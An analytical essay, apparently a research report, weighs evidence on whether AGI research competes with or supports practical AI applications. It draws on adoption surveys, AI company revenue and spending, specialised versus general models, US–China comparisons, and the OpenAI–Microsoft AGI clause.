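The best-known statistic on AI outside software, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, is also one of the least reliable. Estrada (2025) reported it in the Fortune article *MIT report* in August 2025, drawing on *The GenAI Divide*, a report by the NANDA initiative at the MIT Media Lab. Many other publications repeated it, including Forbes, Axios and Harvard Business Review, according to 80,000 Hours.

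Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours checked the report and found that 80% of the companies surveyed had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of those that had, a quarter reported success within six months, by a very demanding standard. Out of every 100 companies, 80 had not tried, 15 had tried without success so far, and 5 had succeeded. The 95% failure rate is right only if the 80 companies that never ran a pilot count as failures. Among the 20 that did, the failure rate was 75%.

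The underlying data may also be unreliable. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, who wants NANDA to publish its full data or retract the report. Even if the data are sound, the report doesn't argue that models are too weak. Fortune (2025) explained three days after Estrada's article that NANDA mostly blamed a "learning gap" in how organisations used the tools. That would support people who want more work on practical uses, but the data are too poor to be strong evidence for any view.

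McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June, is larger and has a more fully disclosed method, though it still relies on what people say about their own organisations. Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Smaller companies stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents thought AI had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39% in the previous year's survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

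At the same time, 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, though this is hard to take as proof after METR's first trial. The profit figure is also limited, because it only records whether AI had any effect on profit and wouldn't change if the typical gain rose from 1% of profit to 4%. But about 6% of respondents, the same share as in 2025, credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant, so large gains don't seem to have become more common.

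Profits can stay flat even when AI is useful. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut prices. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and the insurers could truthfully report no effect on profit.

Nearly three-quarters of the most successful group in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the others, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict from the history of electricity. But the group contained only 92 people, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign. Already well-run companies may also be better at redesigning work and making money from AI.

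McKinsey's respondents don't represent the whole economy. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that they came from 97 countries and that 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses is a better guide to national adoption because it includes far more small firms. Its adoption rate is the share of businesses that have recently used AI, so a bakery that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that rebuilt its whole back office around AI. The rate therefore measures how widely AI has spread, but not how much work it does.

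### What AI companies' revenue shows

AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly, which suggests that their products are useful, but revenue can grow much faster than useful work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per programmer between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending grew about twentyfold, while the number of pull requests per programmer rose about 1.7 times. Part of the increase in spending came from programmers switching from Cursor, whose cost the figures leave out. Even so, anyone who judged AI's usefulness by what this company paid Anthropic would have greatly overestimated how much more work it was getting done.

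The company may still have got good value. If a programmer costs $10,000 a month, $856 adds about 9% to the bill. A 46% increase in useful output would easily justify that, and so would the 30% rise in releases on GitHub. But if the extra software attracted no more customers, as with the new apps, the company would be paying for work that earned it nothing.

Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful when customers could easily stop paying but don't. It is weaker evidence when they buy AI because they fear falling behind or because managers insist on it. He and colleagues mention that Shopify told all its employees to use AI effectively, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Sales to such companies reflect what managers believe about AI, and people can be badly wrong about how much it helps.

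Customers seem to be looking more closely at cost. In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, although 60% expected it to invest more over the next year. Michael Chui, one of the survey's authors, says AI companies have cut the price of each token, but customers' use of tokens has grown faster than prices have fallen. An agent that makes five attempts at a problem brings an AI company more revenue than one that solves it first time, even though the second is more useful.

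Revenue can also understate how useful AI is. Someone who gets good advice from a free chatbot adds nothing to sales, and a business may save far more than it pays. Usage figures capture some of this value. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a nineteenfold increase that year in weekly users of customised chatbots and shared workspaces, and regular use of more than 4,000 such chatbots at the bank BBVA. But these figures don't show whether the bank served its customers any better. Revenue also doesn't show whether an AI company will recover what it has spent on data centres.

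### How each side reads the gap

People who want to put practical uses first see the work of turning code into finished software as neglected. In the 100-day project, cutting the 70 days of work other than coding by 30% would save 21 days, slightly more than AI saves by tripling the speed of coding. A company could try that without waiting for a better model, by training more reviewers or removing unnecessary approvals. The company He and colleagues studied needed ten months to double its output, even with unlimited spending on AI tools.

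But some of that work may remain undone because it is difficult. Companies were trying to shorten meetings and approvals long before they had AI, and have probably already made the easiest cuts.

People who want to build AGI directly can answer that better models are removing the bottleneck. Each generation of coding tools increased releases, and in about a year AI went from reviewing about a fifth of one company's pull requests to reviewing most of them. If models could also test software and work out what customers need, much less of the project would have to wait for people. This argument is fairly convincing for work inside a software company. It is weaker for work that depends on a regulator's approval or a patient's recovery, and customers would still have limited time to use new apps even if the models were perfect.

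The disagreement depends partly on whether programmers improved because of better models or more practice using them. The ten people in both of METR's trials had newer models the second time, but they also had more practice. Researchers tried to separate the two explanations by looking for jumps in output after Anthropic released new models. They found some, but also an equally large jump after a fake release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out. A company could get a clearer answer by giving randomly chosen teams an older model for six months, though METR's experience suggests many programmers would refuse.

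## Whether AGI research takes away from practical uses or supplies them

Christopher Symons complained that people who promote AGI draw resources away from concrete applications. He treats AGI research and practical uses as what economists call *substitutes*, meaning that more of one leaves less of the other. Greg Brockman treats them as *complements*, where more of one makes the other more productive, because he thinks an improvement to OpenAI's general models improves every product built on them.

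Both can be right about the same company. Suppose a company's useful output depends on the quality of its general model multiplied by the work it puts into applications. If the company spends a share *g* of its chips on the general model and the rest on applications, and both matter equally, then

useful output ∝ g × (1 − g).

Raising *g* from 20% to 50% increases useful output by 56%, from 0.16 to 0.25, but raising it further to 80% brings output back down to 0.16. General research supplies practical uses up to a point and then crowds them out, so the effect of doing more depends largely on how much the industry already does.

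The answer may also differ between money, chips and people. An investor who backs OpenAI because of AGI might never have paid for software that reads hospital scans, so cutting AGI research wouldn't necessarily move that money to hospitals. But AI companies can't get enough chips, and those being used to train next year's model can't serve customers at the same time. Skilled researchers are also scarce in the short run, because they take years to train.

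If AGI research takes away from practical uses, we should see companies cancel useful products for lack of chips, specialised systems beat general ones at the same cost, and countries that spend less on frontier models use AI more. If it supplies them, products should get better whenever the general model does, with little extra work from their makers.

### Specialised and general models

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the most successful specialised system. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Without it, biologists have to determine the shape through experiments that can take months or years. DeepMind trained the second version on about 170,000 known structures. In a 2020 competition its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.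 No general model of the time could do anything similar. Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

But AlphaFold also benefited from AGI research. DeepMind's founders set up the company to build AGI, and AlphaFold relies on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which other researchers had developed for translating text. Training AlphaFold also took few chips away from other uses. DeepMind used the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) mentions a new Chinese computing cluster with 100,000 chips, and training AlphaFold would occupy about 0.2% of it.

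AlphaFold needed decades of experimental results in one public database and a clear way to score each prediction. Few fields have both. A shortage of good data may therefore explain the small number of similar successes better than a shortage of chips does.

Finance provides an early example of the opposite result. In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion adjustable values, trained on text that was about half financial. Xianzhi Li and colleagues later compared its published results with those of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before Bloomberg's announcement. On questions that required several calculations from a company's financial report, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was better at picking out names in financial documents. GPT-4 was probably much larger, so the comparison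 doesn't isolate the effect of specialising, but it shows the risk of training a specialised model from scratch while general models are improving quickly.

General models also caught up in competition mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two systems that DeepMind had built for mathematics scored 28 points out of 42. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit. The problems were different in the two years. Google had also given Gemini extra training in mathematics, so even the general system was partly specialised.

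Models' improvement in languages other than English is perhaps the clearest case of general research producing practical uses. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on a broad test of knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in Japanese, 20 points below its English score, while GPT-4o scored about 80%, 9 points below its English score. The share of working-age people in Japan who used generative AI then rose from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in early 2026. In South Korea it rose from 25.9% to 37.1%, and ChatGPT use there surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean.

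Better language skills probably explain only part of this. New national policies were taking effect in Japan at the time, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, so it has a reason to credit them. Still, someone in Seoul could get a more useful assistant without anyone building one specifically for Korea. This also suggests that the disappointment over GPT-5 reflects a rather American perspective, since an improvement that English speakers barely noticed could matter a lot to people who speak other languages.

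### Medical models

Researchers have tested specialised models against general ones most directly in medicine. Some measure what medical training adds by comparing a medical model with the general model it came from. *Medmarks* (2026), a large set of medical tests, found that the medical models did better on most datasets. On open-ended tasks, the Chinese medical model Baichuan M3 scored 0.568, and Qwen3, its general counterpart, scored 0.516.

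*CareMedEval dataset* (2025) found much less benefit from medical training when models had to judge the quality of medical research. Several general models beat their medical versions, and only one pair had a gap too large to put down easily to chance. One medical model, II-Medical-8B, chose exactly the right set of answers only 13% of the time. Medical training may help a model learn facts more than it helps it notice a badly designed trial.

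A hospital would probably care more about how a medical model compares with the best general model it could buy. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), Google's MedGemma averaged 78.5% on psychiatric tasks, slightly behind the general models Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (80.4%). MedGemma had one of the highest scores on multiple-choice questions (87.4%) but trailed top general models on open-ended work. It scored 81.7% for planning a patient's care and 87.7% for answering a series of linked questions, while top general models reached about 96% on tasks of this kind.

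MedGemma is fairly small, so a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. That might be worth losing two points on average, but less so for unusual cases. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025), which tested models that interpret images as well as text, found that specialised models performed poorly on rare types of medical image. The paper suggests that developers might do better to build medical agents on very large general models that have learned to reason.

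These are all written or image tests, and a higher score doesn't guarantee that patients do better. But the results do suggest that practical research can build on general research. MedGemma and Baichuan M3 both began as general models, so most of their abilities came from general research, and their developers then added medical training.

Suppose medical training adds five points to a model's score, and new general models gain five points a year. A medical model that isn't updated will lose its advantage after a year. A developer that repeats the medical training on each new general model can keep the advantage, and patients benefit from both the medical training and the general improvements. Training a financial model from scratch, as Bloomberg did with BloombergGPT, now looks much less attractive than adding financial training to another developer's general model.

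### OpenAI gives up video

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, its video app, which had gone viral after launching the previous September. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided not to offer video generation in ChatGPT and stopped trying to handle shoppers' purchases itself. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and other productive work. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026), Disney then dropped its plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

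Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough chips even for its top priorities, a personal assistant and a problem-solving AI. Kantrowitz reminded him that OpenAI had compared itself to Disney, which can use Mickey Mouse in films, theme parks and a streaming service. Brockman said the comparison was now even more apt, but that Sora was on "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models and that keeping up both was very hard with limited computing power.

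This is good evidence that chips are scarce enough for one project to displace another. It is less clear that AGI research displaced a practical use, because coding assistants and personal assistants are practical too, and many people would consider them more useful than short videos. Axios describes the products OpenAI cut as unprofitable and links the decision to a possible stock market listing. A company with no interest in AGI might have closed Sora for the same reasons.

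OpenAI did, however, drop Sora as a product while its researchers continued their work for use in robotics, which Brockman said was still partly in the research phase. In this case a distant application outlasted an existing one. Outsiders would need to see how OpenAI divides its chips between training, experiments and customers over several years to know whether that is typical.

Brockman's argument also implies that AGI research helps some practical uses much more than others. Applications that can run on the GPT models get better and cheaper as OpenAI improves them, while those that need their own kind of model must compete with the GPT models for chips and staff. Sora lost that competition despite its fame and Disney's support, and a model for predicting the weather or the behaviour of a new material would have neither advantage.

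Hassabis made a related complaint at Davos in January 2026. Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry had "not enough balance" towards work such as curing diseases and finding new energy sources, and that there should be "a lot more examples of AlphaFold-like things". He thought leading companies had a duty to demonstrate such benefits rather than just talk about them. He has an interest in praising AlphaFold, but he was also criticising an industry that includes his own company.

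Hassabis didn't suggest giving up AGI to correct this. The imbalance may not come from AGI research. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions, so most of the benefit went to biologists elsewhere, whereas a company can charge for a coding agent every month. Without AGI as a goal, companies might have used their chips for advertising. Governments and charities could pay for more systems like AlphaFold, at a few hundred chips each, without noticeably slowing anyone's AGI research. Paying enough to keep the researchers might be harder.

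### The theory that spreading technology makes countries powerful

Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu applied the argument to whole countries in their August 2025 op-ed. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes them describing China as "much more focused on using the technology we have now". Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at the legal website Lawfare, made a similar case. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, they wanted the United States to follow China's approach more closely and turn its talent for invention towards practical applications.

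Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers the most developed reason to think that this would make a country more powerful. climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026) reposts part of an interview in which he contrasts an "innovation sprint" to AGI with a "diffusion marathon" to spread AI through the economy over decades. His argument goes like this:

1. A country's long-term economic growth is central to its military and political influence.
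2. General-purpose technologies such as electricity produce much of that growth, but only once they have spread through many industries.
3. The country that gains most is therefore the one that is best at spreading the technology, which may not be the one that invented it.

Ding's example is electricity. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electrical technology, but by 1970 the United States had done the most to spread the use of electricity. Even there, productivity gains were slow to appear because engineers first had to develop other technologies, such as steam turbines. To judge a country's prospects in AI, Ding would look less at OpenAI or DeepSeek than at small businesses in Iowa or the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

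Ding's theory supports the warning about China less than it seems to, because he thinks China is bad at spreading technology. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. CSIS likewise notes that relatively few Chinese companies use cloud computing, which makes it harder to install and upgrade AI across many of them. Someone could accept that spreading AI matters most and still expect the United States to do it better.

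The theory also has a limit, which Ding (2023) acknowledged when he told a US Senate committee that his testimony was about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. If one country built an AI that could quickly break into its rivals' military networks, having many small businesses that use chatbots wouldn't protect those rivals.

According to Programmable Mutter, American policy had recently rested on the belief that whoever reached AGI first would probably win, partly because an AI that improved itself could give its owner a lasting lead. Electricity never gave anyone a lead in this way, so the choice between Ding's marathon and a sprint to AGI depends heavily on whether AI that does AI research will produce the speed-up Dario Amodei expects.

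### Who uses AI more

In August 2025, the same month as the op-ed, China's State Council published the country's main plan for spreading AI, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The plan sets out the "AI Plus" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants "smart terminal devices" and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, and it expects China to become a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. In a follow-up plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated into English by CSET), the government promises to select 1,000 model companies.

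The targets are less demanding than they look. The State Council counts phones, computers, cars and home appliances with AI features as smart devices, and doesn't say what the 70% is a percentage of. If people replace old phones with new ones that include AI, the figure could rise a great deal without changing how anyone works.

Measurements of actual use give conflicting answers about which country is ahead:

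| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS survey) | July 2024 | 65% | 83% |
| AI use (McKinsey survey) | March 2025 | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Working-age people using generative AI (Microsoft) | Early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| People using generative AI (separate national surveys) | Mid-2026 | 61.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 | Over 50% |
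| Factory robots in operation | 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

Only Microsoft measures individual AI use in the United States and China with the same method, and it estimates that use is far higher in the United States. In the first quarter of 2026, use rose by 3 percentage points in the United States and by 0.1 points in China. But Microsoft bases its estimates on data that its own software collects, and Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that these data have limited coverage in parts of China.

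Microsoft's estimate of AI use in China could be far too low. It put use at 16.3% of working-age people in late 2025, which is about 159 million users if China has the roughly 977 million working-age people that CSIS's figures imply. The official China Internet Network Information Center counted 602 million users in December, almost four times as many, according to China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). In the United States, a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, found that 57.9% of working-age adults used generative AI in early 2026, less than twice Microsoft's figure. So Microsoft probably underestimates use in China much more than in the United States.

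The two national surveys don't settle the matter, because their percentages are based on different populations. China's 602 million users were 42.8% of its roughly 1.4 billion people, including young children and the very old. By June 2026 Xinhua reported more than 700 million users. If all of them were of working age, the working-age rate in China would be about 72%, well above the American 61.8%. Some are surely teenagers or pensioners, so the true rate is lower and could be above or below the American one.

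But China was catching up quickly. During 2025 its official rate rose by 25 percentage points, while the American rate rose by about 10. Much of China's growth followed DeepSeek's release of R1, a free general model that other Chinese companies soon added to their own apps. Schmidt could count this growth in favour of his argument, but if a general model started it, it is also evidence that general research supplies practical uses.

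AI use is harder to compare across companies than across individuals. In the United States alone, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. China Innovation Watch reports that AI use among Chinese industrial companies rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, and sees this as a sign that they are moving beyond pilots. The jump is suspiciously large, and China's state planning agency was already citing the 2025 figure in August of that year.

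China's clearest lead is in factory robots. It has five times as many as the United States, but also about four times as many people, so its lead per person is only about 25%. Many factory robots repeat a fixed set of movements and use little or no AI. Factories that have them may be easier to upgrade later than factories without robots, but these robots shouldn't be counted as evidence of AI use.

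### China pursues AGI as well

Schmidt and Xu's comparison also assumes that China has largely chosen applications over AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agreed that American companies' focus on LLMs distracts them from practical applications, and that China was ahead in spreading AI through society. But it said China had "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI, and was trying more routes to it than American companies were, including systems modelled on the brain and AI that controls a physical body.

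The AI Plus plan fits this description. An op-ed in the South China Morning Post says the plan stops short of making AGI a goal, but the plan does call for basic research into AI theory, new model designs, better chips and very large computing clusters. Leaving out the word isn't a reliable guide to a government's priorities. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan, published a month earlier, doesn't mention AGI either. Ding says the American plan treats slow adoption as the main thing holding AI back, so the two governments' plans have more in common than the op-ed suggests.

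Chinese AI companies openly say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal, and that this was a time for technical innovation rather than a boom in applications. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was certain but only the beginning, and that the eventual aim was superintelligence. Alibaba also makes Qwen, which Airbnb uses to answer customers' questions, according to CSIS. Alibaba is therefore pursuing AGI while also supplying practical AI, two goals that the comparison between the United States and China treats as alternatives.

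China may also put less money into frontier models because it has to. According to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025), Schmidt said in September 2025, a month after the op-ed, that American limits on chip exports and a lack of capital had slowed China's pursuit of AGI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), though Chinese state funds make the true gap smaller. Concentrating on applications might therefore make sense for a country with few advanced chips without being the best strategy for a country with many.

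Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports about 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion) of AI investment deals in the first half of 2026, 82% more than in the whole of 2025. If Chinese companies put much of this money into larger general models, that would suggest their earlier restraint was mostly due to a lack of money and chips.

AGI research and practical work can be hard to separate in robotics. CSET says that several leading Chinese scientists consider robots the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a robot can keep learning from what happens when it acts. The 38.2% of Chinese venture capital for AI that went to robotics in 2025 therefore may not reflect only a preference for practical uses. A company that sells a warehouse robot may be collecting the data it needs for a more general one. Brockman gave much the same reason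 for selling office software.

Even if China gains more from applications, it will have done so partly with methods that American companies developed while trying to build AGI. American companies in turn use free Chinese models such as Qwen. A country can save money by applying general research done elsewhere, just as a hospital can by adding medical training to an existing model, but someone still has to do that research.

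## Whether the leaders' words follow evidence or interest

A company can work on AGI and practical products at the same time, so a leader who stops saying "AGI" hasn't necessarily changed what the company builds. People have offered five main explanations for the changes in language, and each predicts something different about which leaders would have changed their language and when.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
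|---|---|
| New evidence | Leaders' dates move after important results, and independent forecasters' dates move the same way |
| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | OpenAI talks AGI up and Microsoft talks it down until the contract changes |
| Raising money | Leaders make bolder claims when they need investors |
| Avoiding regulation | Leaders drop the word, and resist binding rules, when lawmakers threaten to act |
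| Public opinion | Leaders tone down whatever frightens people most as opinion turns against AI |

New evidence explains the leaders' changing dates better than their changing vocabulary. The AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI models, pushed its forecasts back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. Hassabis also brought his date forward in 2026, so he may simply have been responding to the same progress. But the disappointing launch of GPT-5 can't have started Altman's complaints about the term "AGI", because he had called the term "sloppy" seven months earlier. When Musk's predicted date passed without AGI, he replaced it with another that was just as close.

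Amodei kept the same predicted date throughout 2025 while the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later. He may have ignored the evidence or seen better evidence in Anthropic's unreleased models.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had a direct financial interest in whether AGI was declared. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In Goldman's account, the penalty was narrower, and a declaration by OpenAI's non-profit board would restrict Microsoft's access to future technology. On either account, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion,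 stood to lose.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over whether the company had achieved it. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test instead. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

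This test works more like a repayment condition than a definition of intelligence. Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay the investors in full. An unremarkable product could pass if it were profitable enough, and a highly capable system might fail because OpenAI gave it away. The test also depended on the *ability* to earn profits, so someone might have had to judge a forecast of future earnings.

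The clause may have affected more than what executives said in interviews. Goldman cites a Wired report that people inside OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. She also reports that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause in August 2025 and had considered walking away from the deal.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud service would remain the only one to offer OpenAI's models to programmers through an API. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition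 of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again on 27 April. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

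OpenAI had a reason to want new terms whether or not AGI was close. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use a large amount of computing capacity based on Amazon's chips. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute that deal. Under the April terms, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

The contract explains Microsoft's statements about AGI better than OpenAI's. Satya Nadella called declarations of AGI "benchmark hacking" in February 2025, when one could have badly hurt his company. Romero (2025) says in *Inside the AI Industry's Plot to Kill AGI* that Nadella was terrified of losing access to OpenAI's technology.

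Altman should have done the opposite, but he called AGI "not a super-useful term" in August 2025, while the clause was still in force. Perhaps he wanted to reassure Microsoft during the negotiations. But if the contract could have led him either to promote AGI or to play it down, it doesn't explain much. Four months after the clause ended, he made his most definite claim, that OpenAI would have a system he'd call AGI by the end of 2026. The clause also can't explain what leaders at Google, Anthropic or Meta said.

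### Whether dropping the word helps avoid regulation

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks Altman wanted to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building more powerful models. He told Goldman that it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI "in private with their investors", and compared the companies to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

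Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a warning that applies regardless of anyone's motives. He says that some companies are explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that this is dangerous whatever they call it. OpenAI's behaviour supports his claim about the aim, since after the August retreat it set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

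In Altman's defence, the term "AGI" is ill-defined. A salesman who doubted that cocaine was a drug would be absurd, because cocaine has a chemical formula, but AGI has no definition that exact. Even with billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft resorted to a profit figure and then a panel of experts to decide what counts as AGI. Altman's complaint could be both correct and convenient for OpenAI.

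It's less clear that dropping the word "AGI" would protect a company. A law can require tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power without defining AGI. The law that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would similarly apply to frontier models. Avoiding the word would help a company most if it made lawmakers feel less urgency.

The timing doesn't fit Tegmark's explanation very well. By August 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI czar, was calling AGI "overhyped", so the federal government was unlikely to regulate it soon. Political pressure grew during 2026, but Altman became more willing to predict AGI, and he agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to slow down.

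Altman seems to choose his words for his audience. Romero points out that Altman wrote about competition with China in the Washington Post in July 2024 without mentioning AGI. The companies may also want regulation they find acceptable. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) links to a column that calls the industry's proposals "tantamount to self-regulation". That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it doesn't explain why anyone would stop saying "AGI".

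### What the companies spent

Leaders increased their companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips) after August 2025. If they had privately lost confidence in AI that month, they should have started to cut it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast in February that it would spend about $75 billion in 2025. It raised this to $85 billion in July and to $91–93 billion in October. Meta's forecast rose from $60–65 billion in January to $66–72 billion in July and $70–72 billion in October.

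Companies plan data centres well in advance, so their spending in August partly reflected earlier decisions. The October forecasts are more useful because both companies had seen GPT-5 and its reception by then.

Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also put around $20 billion into AI in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. More than half of its capital spending that year went to AI infrastructure, though its AI division reportedly lost billions.

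Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026.

These promises would be reckless if Anthropic expected demand for AI to collapse, but they don't require AGI. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, it would make about $67 billion a year, just enough to cover those payments before any other costs. thezvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would require more growth.

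High spending is good evidence that leaders expected people to keep buying AI, but much weaker evidence about when they expected AGI, because the same chips can train a new model or run a coding assistant for customers. A company might also keep spending because it fears losing customers to a rival.

### What the companies told investors

Talk of AGI has helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars, according to Goldman, which suggests that a company short of money should talk about AGI more. But Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, told her that the retreat from such talk was "very healthy" because markets reward execution rather than vague promises of superintelligence. His view implies that companies can also appeal to investors by toning down their AGI claims.

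Romero combines the two. He argues that AGI was a "totem" that justified huge spending while companies needed a grand vision, and that they then abandoned it to look respectable in Washington and on Wall Street. He gives his theory a 75–80% chance of being right but admits he has "only breadcrumbs" of evidence. The theory's main weakness is that it can explain leaders promoting AGI, redefining it or dropping it, but doesn't predict which they will do next.

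Share listings are a better test because they have dates. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were moving ahead with plans to list. The table compares the listings with what leaders said in the same months.

| 2026 | Filing or listing | What leaders said |
|---|---|---|
| May | SpaceX publishes its filing | Altman says he was wrong about AI's effect on jobs |
| June | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose confidential drafts | Amodei asks for mandatory testing of AI models |
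| August | | Altman predicts a system he would call AGI by the end of the year |
| September | | Amodei asks the industry to slow down |
| October | Anthropic publishes its filing | |
| November | Anthropic's shares start trading | Amodei asks for a law that could block new models |

SpaceX best fits the explanation that leaders' words follow their financial interests. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), AI made up 93% of the market that the rocket company claimed it could pursue. Most of that AI share was business software, so SpaceX was making a very bold claim about practical AI.

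Self-interest explains Amodei's statements less well. He asked for limits on his own industry six weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus for investors, and again eleven days after its shares began trading. Critics could say that strict rules would protect a leading company from new competitors. But a law that let the government block Anthropic's next model would also be a serious risk for its shareholders.

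Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had set. The offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Amodei's September essay evidently didn't scare investors away. But his reputation might affect the value of the shares, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists it among the risks in the prospectus.

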